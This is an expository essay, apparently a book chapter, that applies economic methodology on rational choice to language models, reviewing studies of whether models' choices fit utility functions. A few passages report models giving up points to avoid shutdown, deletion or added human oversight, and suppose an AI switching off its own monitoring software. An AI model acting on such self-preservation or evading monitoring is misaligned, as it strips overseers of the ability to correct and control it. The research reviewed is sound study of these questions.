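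Suppose a $4 bottle of dishwashing liquid cleans 400 plates and a watered-down $3 bottle cleans 150. The cheaper bottle costs twice as much per plate. If most shoppers compare only the prices on the bottles, the watery brand will sell well in a town of any size. In 1985 Thomas Russell and Richard Thaler showed that competition need not correct such mistakes, even when some shoppers know better. Careful shoppers can buy the better brand, but they can't easily profit from other people's error. In a financial market they could sell an overpriced asset short, which means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back after its price falls, but nobody can do that with dishwashing liquid.

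Errors can also affect the choices of people who don't share them. John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman argued in 1985 that the effect of naive people on the overall outcome depends on whether others gain by choosing differently from them or by choosing the same thing. If too many drivers take one route on a congested road network, better-informed drivers gain by taking another, which offsets the mistake. But when people benefit from using the same thing as others, such as a computer system, the well-informed have a reason to follow the naive.

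We can see how much this matters with some arithmetic. Suppose the right price for a group of sellers falls from 18 to 6, but a quarter of them go on charging 18. If the rest simply charge 6, the average is 9. Now suppose it pays to stay close to the competition, and each of the sensible sellers adds to 6 four-fifths of the gap between the average price and 6. The average P then satisfies

P = 0.25 × 18 + 0.75 × [6 + 0.8(P − 6)],

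which gives P = 13.5. The sensible sellers charge 12, even though they know that 6 would be right if everyone charged it. If it paid them to go below 6 by four-fifths of the gap instead, the average would be about 7.9.

Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran tested this mechanism in experiments that they discussed in a 2005 review. In one, published in 2001, groups of four people played firms that set prices over many rounds. Each player did best by charging more when the others charged more. The experimenters then announced a two-thirds cut in the money supply, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 18 to 6. Prices fell slowly when the payoff tables were in money, which players had to correct for the new price level. They fell much faster when the tables showed real purchasing power, or when computers that always gave the best response played the other three firms. Much of the delay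 therefore came from players who expected other people to adjust slowly. In a later experiment, Fehr and Tyran changed the payoffs so that players did best by setting low prices when others set high ones, and prices adjusted almost at once.

Anyone who claims that individual errors won't matter for a market has to show that the errors are mostly independent, that they don't lean in one direction, and that other people don't gain by going along with them. Experiments on individuals can help test this claim. Kahneman and Tversky found large majorities making the same inconsistent choices between gambles, so those errors should still show up when individual choices are added together.

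### One system, or 10,000 copies

Economists can predict rice sales without correctly predicting what any particular shopper will buy. But much of the concern about advanced AI is about what a single system might do once. Suppose an AI system that manages a company's computers can switch off the software that monitors it. If the ideal-agent model predicts that the system won't switch it off, but it does, there are no other choices to average this one with.

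Developers do run many copies of the same system, and then someone might hope that the copies' errors cancel. Suppose n copies each make an error with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ. The sum of the errors has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², and dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

If 10,000 copies of an AI system make uncorrelated errors, the standard deviation of their average error is 0.01σ, where σ is the standard deviation of one copy's error. If the correlation between any two copies' errors is 0.5, it is about 0.71σ, about the same as for two systems with independent errors. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises it to 0.10σ, ten times the uncorrelated value. With a positive correlation ρ, adding more copies can't bring it below √ρ × σ.

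Copies of a language model have the same parameters, so they share whatever tendencies training gave them. They differ in the input they get and in the random element in how they pick words. Averaging over many copies evens out the random differences but leaves the shared tendencies, so the copies' behavior becomes more predictable without becoming more rational. Suppose a model approves a certain kind of bad loan 70 percent of the time. If 10,000 copies each see such an application, they will approve about 7,000 of them, almost certainly between 6,800 and 7,200. Someone who has measured the 70 percent rate can predict that total very well, while someone who assumes the model chooses like an ideal lender will predict zero.

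Shared tendencies can also make a market of AI systems less stable than a market of Becker's shoppers, whose purchases shift gradually when a price changes. If 10,000 shopping agents run on the same model and all prefer the cheaper of two similar brands, a one-cent price change may move every sale from one brand to the other.

### How alike different models are

Using models from several companies would help if those models made different mistakes. To measure how similar models' answers are, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2,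 where 1 is the maximum. Answers from the same model to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases, and average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two versions of the model Qwen gave exactly the same one.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that unrelated requests are the wrong comparison. Two answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ, as when one compares time to a river and another to a thief. They found that pairs with different ideas typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 percent of them exceed 0.8. Pairs of answers to the same request in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains,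 but it is much smaller than it first appeared.

Another of the original results is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about 8 models on average. The number would be 1 if each model's answers formed a separate group. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, so 8 is closer to separate groups than to complete mixing.

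Still, the models' ideas were concentrated. Schaeffer and colleagues labeled the metaphors from 43 of the original models and found a river in 90 percent of the answers, compared with 81 percent for 15 newer models. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so we would need human answers to know whether these rates are unusual. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some submissions online but did not use them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

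In 2025, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared models with people on standard creativity tests. According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, they found that models' answers were much more alike than people's. This comparison is better evidence that models are unusually similar, though the tests cover only a narrow kind of task.

We can't put a similarity of 0.8 into the formula as ρ, because ρ measures how correlated the systems' errors are, and two systems can also agree because both are right. In a 2025 study that bears more directly on errors, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, which makes it harder to use one advanced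 model to catch another's mistakes.

Different instructions can make answers less alike. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for more unusual metaphors, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. Copies of a model that work for different users may therefore give more varied answers than copies that all get the same request, but they will still share any mistake that the model makes regardless of its instructions.

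The argument from constraints applies to AI more easily than the argument from averaging, because a constraint can work on a single system. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss in Anthropic's office shop. Software that blocked every sale below cost, like the limit on Gode and Sunder's traders, would have prevented those sales whatever the model preferred. Someone predicting the shop's behavior could then rely on the limit, as long as the model could not bypass it.

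## Tests of language models as utility maximizers

Averaging can't smooth out the choices of a single AI system, so anyone who models that system as a utility maximizer needs evidence from its own choices. Language models are convenient to test because researchers can ask one the same question a thousand times in an afternoon, and each new conversation begins with no memory of the others. A shopper, by contrast, may remember her first answer when an economist repeats a question.

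### GPT-3.5 on a budget

In 2023, Yiting Chen and three coauthors gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, a test that economists use on people. As the economist Andrews recounts in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the model divided budgets between two goods at varying prices, in tasks about risk, time, other people's payoffs and food. The researchers then checked whether its choices satisfied GARP, the consistency condition for utility maximization. Its average efficiency on Afriat's measure was above 99.7 percent in all four domains, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. A score of 99.7 percent means that cutting every budget by 0.3 percent is enough to remove the contradictions.

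How impressive this is depends on how hard the test is to pass. The random shopper described earlier, who faced two sets of prices for a week each, failed only one time in nine. If she shopped for five weeks at each set of prices, she would fail 75 percent of the time, and if she shopped for ten, 97 percent. Andrews accepts that Chen and colleagues' test was demanding enough for their purposes, but notes that it used only two goods and fairly few budgets.

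Testing more budgets would not rule out simple rules, though. A model that always splits its money equally between the two goods satisfies GARP on any set of budgets, and so does one that always spends everything on the same good. Each rule maximizes some utility function, so it should pass the test, but neither involves weighing one good against the other. A model that passes may also still violate GARP in later choices.

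### A utility function for 500 outcomes

Budget tests only work for things with prices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wanted to know whether a model has one ranking of almost anything that could happen. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and tested 23 language models in this way:

1. They showed the model two outcomes and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.
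2. They usually asked ten times, then swapped the order of the outcomes and asked again. This gave the share of answers that favored each outcome.
3. They fitted a utility function to these shares and used it to decide what to ask next. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they concentrated on outcomes that seemed close in utility or that had come up in few comparisons.
4. They checked whether the fitted utilities predicted the model's choices between pairs they had left out.

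The fitted function allows for inconsistent answers. It treats the utility of each outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5. The model should pick the better outcome 84 percent of the time. If the means are 2 apart, it should do so 98 percent of the time. Ramsey measured distances between utilities with lotteries, while this method infers them from how reliably the model chooses.

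The utility function fit the choices of more capable models better. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. As scores rose, the utilities predicted more of the left-out choices, and the models made fewer circular choices among three outcomes. In the largest models, less than 1 percent of triples were circular. A model that answered at random would be circular on 25 percent of triples, since two of the eight ways to answer three paired questions form a cycle.

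Even a crude ranking of outcomes can produce a cycle rate below 1 percent. Suppose a model sorts the outcomes into six equally large grades, from terrible to wonderful, and answers at random when two outcomes have the same grade. A cycle is possible only if all three outcomes share a grade, which happens one time in 36, and random answers then form a cycle a quarter of the time. The cycle rate is therefore 0.7 percent. This model does have a utility function, with many ties, and it reliably prefers outcomes in higher grades. But the function is useless for predicting choices between outcomes of the same grade, and close choices like these are usually the ones we can't already guess.

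Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the utility of each lottery with the average utility of its prizes. This test is harder to pass by accident because the fitting method doesn't force the two to agree. The gap was smaller in more capable models, even when the model had to estimate the odds itself, as with the winner of an election.

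They also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 percent of the time. That is probably well above chance, but a utility maximizer would have answered differently almost 40 percent of the time.

### When the model always answers "A"

Some models' answers depend on which option comes first. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in either order. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a tie. In support of their conclusion, they found that the utilities predicted left-out choices better with this averaging.

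The example doesn't quite establish indifference. A slight improvement to one option could distinguish indifference from a gap in the model's preferences, but an increase from $3,000 to $10,000 is too large to do so. Averaging also hides the order effect, which matters for predicting a particular answer. A user asks a question in one order, and in that order the model isn't split between the options at all.

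### Models that had to do the tasks they chose

Saying that it would like a kayak has no consequences for a model, so *AI Revealed Preferences* had 20 models from ten companies choose between tasks and then perform the one they chose. In one experiment, a model picked between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, which could be tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, or creative, like inventing joke expansions for acronyms. In another, it picked which of two questions to answer. The last experiment used professional tasks from 44 occupations. To save money, the researchers cut off the work on these tasks after 300 tokens (word fragments), but the models didn't know that when they chose.

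The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Nearly all of them ranked "leisure" questions highest, which the researchers had built by working backward from what models write when told to write anything. The models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Among occupations, professional, scientific and technical work ranked high and real estate low. Developers had no obvious reason to train models to dislike real estate, but the researchers caution that a model may be reacting to some other feature of the tasks that happens to correlate with the occupation label.

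They put these preferences on the scale that chess players use for ratings, and added a term for position. If two options have ratings R₁ and R₂, and b is the model's bias toward whichever comes first, it picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + 10^[−(R₁ − R₂ + b)/400]).

A model with a bias of 200 picks the first of two equally attractive options 76 percent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 on the professional tasks, so it would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks about 257 times for every time it picked the second. Its bias on the questions was 483, while the gap between the best-liked and worst-liked categories of question was typically a little over 600. Models that reason before answering were much less biased on average.

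This correction makes the ratings more accurate, but the researchers did not apply it when they counted cycles. For every three options the model had compared with one another, they checked whether its actual choices formed a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Because they randomized the order of the options, a model that always chose the first one would produce cycles in a quarter of these triples, the same rate as a model that chose at random.

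Position bias could explain part of the finding that more capable models are more consistent. On the questions, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67, and it was still −0.60 without the six models that had the strongest position biases. On the professional tasks, leaving out the seven most biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance. The researchers prefer the figures for all 20 models because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for describing behavior. But if weak models produce cycles mainly because they favor the first option, the trend shows that more capable models have less of this bias, and is weaker evidence about whether they are acquiring a utility function.

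The test also could not detect cycles that ran through several sets of questions. The 200 questions came in twenty sets of ten, and the models compared questions only within a set.

### Finer comparisons

If low cycle rates can come from a coarse ranking, a better test uses options that differ by small steps. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, each slightly better than the last in one respect. They kept 100 ladders after checking that the steps were improvements. They had models compare each version with the same 30 other statements, repeating each comparison 20 times.

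A model with a stable ranking should pick a better version of a statement over a given rival at least as often as it picks a worse version. It fails if it picks the fourth version over the rival 50 percent of the time but the fifth, which is better, only 48 percent of the time. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 percent of these seven-step comparisons passed. When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time, so they could order the versions but often didn't keep to that order when comparing them with something else.

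The test is strict because one small dip counts as a failure. Seven different numbers in random order have a 1 in 5,040 chance of being in rising order, so a model that passes more than half the time does far better than chance. But a model can also pass easily by choosing the ladder's statement at all seven steps, or at none. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, about 80 percent. Only 58 percent of its comparisons showed a statistically significant trend across the steps, so at least 22 percent must have passed without one.

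Ajayi and colleagues also show that a formula can fit the choices well despite these failures. They fitted one to 80 percent of the data and used it to predict the rest. Given one comparison that the ladder's statement had won and one that it had lost, the formula gave the statement a higher chance of winning the first about 92 percent of the time. When they scrambled the steps, the figure fell to 66 percent. So the models responded to the improvements, and a utility function would predict most of their choices, but many of the small steps were out of order.

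Larger models were not consistently better. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25 percent of the time, the middle one 54 percent and the largest 41 percent. This may not contradict the trend Mazeika and colleagues found. A model can learn to rank kayaks above asteroids long before it can keep seven similar statements in order. Developers also often train small models to imitate larger ones, so size is a poor guide to capability. Reasoning before answering raised the three scores to 58, 74 and 59 percent.

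### How the prompt changes the preferences

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the prompts affected the utilities they obtained. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabeled the options and placed the questions after long excerpts of programming work. GPT-4o's utilities in these conditions correlated strongly with one another. This is good evidence that the answers are not arbitrary, although many close choices could still flip despite a strong correlation across hundreds of outcomes.

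These changes were irrelevant to the choice, and models are more easily swayed by information that seems relevant. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) told models about people who had chosen, for example, 28 "Tenits" over 26 "Tanas," two made-up currencies. The people may have just wanted the larger number, but the models then strongly favored Tenits in their own choices. ChatGPT-4o's explanations always described the people as preferring that currency. The effect weakened as copying these people became more expensive, so the models did weigh it against money. A utility function fitted to choices made without the information about other people would not have captured this effect.

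Assigning a model a role can have a similar effect. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model that it was, for example, a biotechnology expert or an economist made its choices substantially less consistent with GARP.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested models on medical decisions, a more realistic case. They gave each model descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. The model could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability that the patient was ill. The researchers then looked for the disutilities of a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained its decisions.

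Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for a deferral, and let p be the probability of disease. The expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing the disease and 4p for ruling it out. A system that minimizes expected loss should diagnose the disease if p is above 50 percent, rule it out if p is below 12.5 percent, and otherwise defer. A model that defers when p is 60 percent can't be minimizing expected loss with these values.

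The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with two amounts of reasoning. The best-fitting costs matched between 61 and 82 percent of each model's decisions. The costs that the models stated themselves matched only 24 to 60 percent, so the models' stated preferences were a poor guide to their choices. The higher figures also call for some caution, because in some settings the models deferred almost every time, and a low cost of deferral perfectly fits a model that always defers.

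Adding a probability of disease to the prompt should change what a model believes about the patient but not its costs. In the study's most revealing test, Yamin and colleagues used each model's original costs to predict how much the true probability would improve its decisions. The predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement. When the researchers re-estimated the costs from decisions made with the new prompt, the correlation rose to 0.75. The models now acted as if deferring had a higher cost. Their decisions also became more consistent, matching the newly fitted costs 85 to 100 percent of the time.

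A utility function described the behavior under each prompt well, but the function differed between prompts. In Musgrave's terms, the domain of the utility model was a single way of asking the question. Telling a language model which costs to use only partly solved the problem. Its implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but they often stopped short or overshot, and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning they moved the wrong way in a quarter of cases.

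### Whether the preferences guide action

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. The calculation is cause for concern only if the ranking influences what the model does when it isn't asked to compare lives.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models' preferences affect their performance by promising them outcomes they had ranked highly in return for better work. *AI Revealed Preferences* summarizes the result as no reliable effect. The first paper concludes that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences motivate the model or affect its behavior elsewhere. The incentive may also have failed because the models didn't believe the promise, since a prompt can't deliver a horse or reduce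 global poverty, or because they were already doing their best. But anyone who treats the fitted utilities as goals has to explain why offering more utility had no reliable effect.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested whether models would give up points in a game to avoid outcomes that might matter to an AI. A model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Picking 3 also had a consequence, such as a loss of computing power, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a variant, picking 2 earned free time. If a model dislikes deletion, it should take the three points when the severity is low and give them up when it is high. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did roughly this, switching between severity 4 and 5.

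Of 48 combinations of model and scenario, Mikaelson and colleagues classified 5 as showing coherent trade-offs, 17 as showing weak ones and 26 as showing none. They see this as evidence that the models lack unified preferences.

That conclusion doesn't follow for many of the 26. The prompt told the model that its goal was to maximize points, so a model that picked 3 every time was following instructions, and its choices were consistent. Claude Opus 4.1 always took the three points when the penalty was shutdown or reduced computing power, but gave them up at almost any risk of deletion. A utility function can easily fit those priorities, though they may be strange.

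The irregular responses are better evidence of incoherence. In 22 combinations, the model's tendency to take the points rose and fell as the consequence got worse, or changed in some other uneven way. Chance explains part of this. With 50 answers at each level, the measured rate for a model that takes the points 80 percent of the time will often be off by 5 or 6 percentage points. But chance can't explain the largest swings, from always taking the points to never taking them.

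### Random errors on longer tasks

All these tests use brief choice tasks, but the ideal-agent model matters most for systems that work for hours. An agent with the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time it attempts a task, whereas one that becomes incoherent should fail differently each time.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these kinds of failure by running a model repeatedly on the same task. They split its error into bias, which is the part that repeats, and variance, which changes from run to run. For a numerical answer scored by squared error,

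average error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues measure incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but it comes entirely from variance.

On every task and leading model they tested, this share rose as the model reasoned more and took more actions. Making the model larger raised it in some experiments and lowered it in others, so they doubt that scale alone will remove it. This is evidence that a system that fails on a long task is unlikely to look like a competent agent pursuing the wrong goal.

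Incoherence, measured as variance's share of total error, is weaker evidence about how dangerous or unpredictable a system is overall. If training cuts a model's bias² from 80 to 5 and its variance from 20 to 5, its incoherence rises from 20 to 50 percent, even though its total error falls from 100 to 10. The measure also treats a system that deliberately varies its methods and gets different results the same as one that blunders.

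The finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that reasoning makes models more consistent. Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on and off for short comparisons, while Hägele and colleagues looked at how failures change as models reason more and take more steps. A little reasoning may be enough for a model to decide which of two statements is better, but each further step in a long task is another chance to make a mistake.

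### Training models to satisfy the axioms

So far the axioms have served as a test of finished models. Andrews proposes to use them in training as well. A program would generate choice problems, collect the model's answers and calculate a penalty for inconsistency, which training would reduce. No one would have to label the right answers, because the penalty depends only on how consistent the answers are with one another.

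For probabilities, the penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of bets that a Dutch book could make against the model. The system that gave rain 70 percent and no rain 40 percent would lose 10 cents on two $1 tickets, so its penalty is 0.05. For budgets, the penalty is how far Afriat's efficiency falls below 100 percent, which would be 0.2 for the shopper who was 80 percent efficient. Andrews adds a third penalty, based on work by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, for investment choices that no single combination of beliefs and utilities can explain. He found no study that had run that test on language models, so we have little direct evidence on whether their beliefs and preferences fit together as Savage's theorem requires.

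Some evidence suggests that such training could work. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Nikhil Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its forecasts also became more consistent, though they hadn't rewarded consistency. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to choose between outcomes as a simulated citizens' assembly would. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73 to 91 percent. But when asked open questions, it named its highest-utility option 30 percent of the time, down from 37 percent before the training. The training changed which option the model picked from a pair, but it didn't make the model's open answers match those picks more often.

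A model can also reduce the penalties to zero without learning anything useful. It could split every budget equally, for example, or treat every combination of events as equally likely, which is consistent but gives poor forecasts. Andrews states that coherence doesn't show whether a model's goals or beliefs are good, and he would combine the penalties with other training signals.

If developers adopt this method, a high score on a consistency test will be weaker evidence for Omohundro's prediction that capable systems tend to develop stable preferences. That tendency is one possible explanation when a model is consistent without having been trained to be. If the developer trained the model on problems like those in the test, the training is enough to explain the score. Researchers would have to find out what the training included and then test the model on choices of a quite different kind.

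The source of the consistency matters less to someone who only wants predictions. Friedman could say that if training makes a system choose like a utility maximizer in its actual work, the ideal-agent model will predict that work, whether the consistency came from intelligence or from a penalty. But Andrews recommends assigning a role to each batch of problems, such as weather forecaster or household shopper, and requiring consistency only within the batch. A system could pass every batch with a different utility function for each role, and an analyst who had measured one of those functions would still not know the system's preferences in another role.

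## Predicting behavior under new conditions

A utility function fitted to a language model's past choices often predicts its next choice of the same kind, but it does worse when the prompt or the assigned role changes. Friedman's rule that a theory should be judged by its predictions gives little help here, because only predictions that have already been checked can be used to judge a theory, and people mostly want a theory for cases that nobody has checked. Friedman himself admitted that a theory that succeeds for one purpose may not succeed for another.

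### Hausman's used car

In *Why Look Under the Hood?*, first published in 1992, Hausman reconstructs an argument that he thinks economists have found persuasive in Friedman's essay. It relies on what he calls "narrow predictive success," which means correct predictions about only those phenomena that a theory's designers wanted to explain. The argument has three steps:

1. A good theory has narrow predictive success.
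2. Therefore, the only test of a theory is whether it has narrow predictive success.
3. Therefore, nothing else about a theory matters when we judge it, including whether its assumptions are realistic.

Hausman grants the first step for the sake of argument, and the third follows from the second. To show that the second doesn't follow from the first, he applies the same reasoning to a used car. A good used car drives safely, cheaply and comfortably. A road test would then be the only test of a used car, and nothing a mechanic found under the hood would matter.

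Hardly anyone would buy a car after only a test drive. If a buyer knew how the car would do on every future trip, she would have no reason to open the hood, since she cares only about how it drives. But she gets to drive it for only twenty minutes on nearby streets, and a mechanic who finds a cracked belt can warn her about problems next winter that the drive didn't reveal. Similarly, the first step of the argument for judging a theory only by its predictions concerns everything the theory will ever predict about its subject, but the evidence available for the second step covers only a sample of those predictions.

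Hausman thinks a mechanic's inspection is most useful when the car has broken down or when its owner wants to use it in new conditions. Some faults don't matter, such as a broken air conditioner in Alaska. A long record also reduces the need for an inspection, as with a friend's old Mustang that has run without trouble for seven years. Theories don't wear out as cars do, but a generalization can fail just as suddenly if economists don't know its limits. He adds that a computer program's success in a few cases is no reason to stop studying its code.

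The blog series *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* applies this to statistical models. Suppose a shop has sold a product at prices between $5 and $10, and two models fit its sales equally well. One is a U-shaped curve that predicts that sales rise with price above $12. The other is a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups and makes one prediction for each group, so it predicts the same sales at $20 as at $10. We can't tell from the sales data which model to trust at $20, but the curve's formula shows that it will go wrong there.

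Predictions about new conditions also test a theory, as Friedman could point out, but a government choosing a policy has to decide before the results are known. Friedman partly granted this when he wrote that economists must sometimes judge a theory before they have a satisfactory test.

### The Lucas critique

A decade before Friedman's essay, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo also used a car to make a point about prediction. Someone who drives on a flat, dry road can work out exactly how fast the car goes for each position of the gas pedal, without knowing anything about engines. The rule works well until the driver reaches a hill or someone changes the engine. Haavelmo wanted economists to look for relations that would still hold after such changes.

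In economics, the people whose behavior a rule describes may react to a change in conditions. Lucas used this point in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) to criticize the large statistical models economists used to compare government policies. He granted that the models forecast the next few quarters well, because forecasters regularly re-estimated the equations and corrected for recent errors. But he argued that this success was no evidence of how accurate the models would be under a different policy.

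One of his examples is consumer spending, which we can illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose people spend 90 percent of any rise in what they regard as their lasting income. They estimate lasting income by giving a weight of one tenth to this year's income and nine tenths to the income they expect in later years. In the past, an unexpected extra $100 has usually left their income about $30 higher in the following years. So they count it as 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 30 = $37 of lasting income and spend $33 of it. An economist who studies the record will find a reliable rule that people spend a third of any unexpected rise in the first year.

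The government now announces that everyone will receive an extra $100 a year permanently. This raises lasting income by $100, so people spend $90 more in the first year, but the rule predicts $33. If the government instead announces a single payment of $100, lasting income rises by only $10 and people spend $9, but the rule still predicts $33. The rule fails in both cases because it reflects what people used to expect, and the announcement changed their expectations.

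Such errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit for buying equipment would increase investment, implicitly assuming that firms expected the credit to last. Governments often intend such a credit to bring investment forward in a slump, which requires firms to expect it to end. Lucas considered a credit available in about one year out of six. He calculated that if firms already know this pattern, switching the credit on raises the amount of capital they want about 4.5 times as much as Hall and Jorgenson's assumption implies, though realistic delays in investment would probably make the ratio somewhat smaller.

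Lucas used the same reasoning on the Phillips curve and acknowledged that Friedman had anticipated him. A baker who sees the price of bread rise unexpectedly can't tell at first whether bread has become more valuable or all prices have gone up. She should bake more only in the first case. If both kinds of surprise have been equally variable, she attributes half the rise to bread becoming more valuable. If a new policy quadruples the variance of the general price level, she attributes only a fifth of the rise to bread, and she increases her baking much less in response to the same price rise. A government that tries to exploit the old relation between prices and output therefore weakens it.

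Lucas's remedy was to model the decisions behind the rule. If economists know what people want and expect, they can work out how those people will respond to a policy they understand. This is perhaps the best argument for the ideal-agent model of AI. Someone who has watched a commuter take the same road every day can predict tomorrow's route, but needs to know that she is going to work to predict what she will do if the road is closed. Similarly, if an AI system has stable goals, knowing them may let researchers predict its behavior in situations where its past behavior is no guide.

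The remedy works only if the goals stay the same. In an essay that Hausman reprints, Hoover objects that Lucas and his allies were so committed to the assumption that agents optimize that no data could make them reconsider it. When a prediction failed, they could always conclude that they had misspecified the agent's problem. Hoover asks what supports the theory if economic observation doesn't.

Researchers can check whether a language model's fitted goals stay the same. In a study of medical decisions, Yamin and colleagues estimated a model's beliefs and costs separately, then tried to change one while predicting that the other would stay fixed. When they told the model which costs to use, the predicted and actual improvements in its decisions had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used costs re-estimated from the new decisions, but a forecast could not have used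 those costs because they were estimated after the fact.

In one prompt, the researchers gave each model a probability of disease that it had produced in a separate conversation about the same patient. This gave the model no information it couldn't have worked out from the patient's description. Yet the models deferred less often, just as they did when given the true probability. Unlike Lucas's consumers, who changed their behavior because they learned something about the future, these models changed theirs because the prompt mentioned a number.

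### Whether economics needs facts about the mind

In their 2008 essay "The Case for Mindless Economics," Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued against looking at what produces behavior, though this seems a natural step if rules fitted to behavior can break. They were criticizing neuroeconomics, which uses brain scans and similar evidence to study economic choices.

*The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a set of slides for a talk by Pesendorfer, argues that economic models make no assumptions about the physiology of the brain and draw no conclusions about it, so evidence from neuroscience can't refute them. A neuroscientist may say that people avoid risk out of fear, which depends largely on the amygdala, a part of the brain. An economist may say that a person is risk-averse if each extra dollar adds less to her utility than the last. They use the same words for different things, and neither contradicts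 the other.

In the slides, Pesendorfer also examines a theory by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people compare each option with the one they expect to end up choosing, and feel gains and losses relative to it. He presents a proof that, if we observe only choices, this theory allows exactly the same patterns as a simpler one. The simpler theory assumes only that a person can compare any two options, perhaps with cycles, and picks one at least as good as every other available option. On this view, the psychology offers an explanation of the choices but no additional predictions. But the proof does not specify which features of an option count as gains or losses. Kőszegi and Rabin wanted to use psychology to identify those features, and once they are specified, the theory rules out more patterns of choice.

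In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer replies that a theory based on past choices has little to offer when a product is new, and companies and regulators need forecasts for new products. He also points out that about a dozen theories can explain why people avoid gambles with unknown odds, and that evidence from the brain could help narrow them down. He compares this with the theory of the firm, which long treated a firm as a single unit that turned labor and capital into goods. Economists later learned more by modeling the contracts among its owners, managers and workers, though the simpler model remained useful.

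Gul and Pesendorfer challenged neuroeconomists to show that a brain scan could measure a parameter of choice. Camerer cites a 2005 experiment he coauthored, in which people who were more averse to unknown odds showed more activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. By extending this relation to zero activity, the researchers predicted that the parameter for this aversion would be 0.85 in patients with damage to that region. The value later estimated from the patients' own choices was 0.82. One close match in one group of patients isn't much evidence, and another result he cites, on purchases of consumer goods, improved only modestly on predictions from people's stated preferences. Still, the first prediction was about people whose choices hadn't been used to make it.

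Guala's view that a preference is a disposition to choose, whatever produces it, suggests a middle position. Economists can work with preferences without describing the brain as long as conditions stay roughly the same, but what produces the preferences becomes important when conditions change. Similarly, we can rely on sugar's disposition to dissolve in tea without knowing any chemistry, but a cook who has only ever used water would need a chemist to tell her that sugar won't dissolve in oil.

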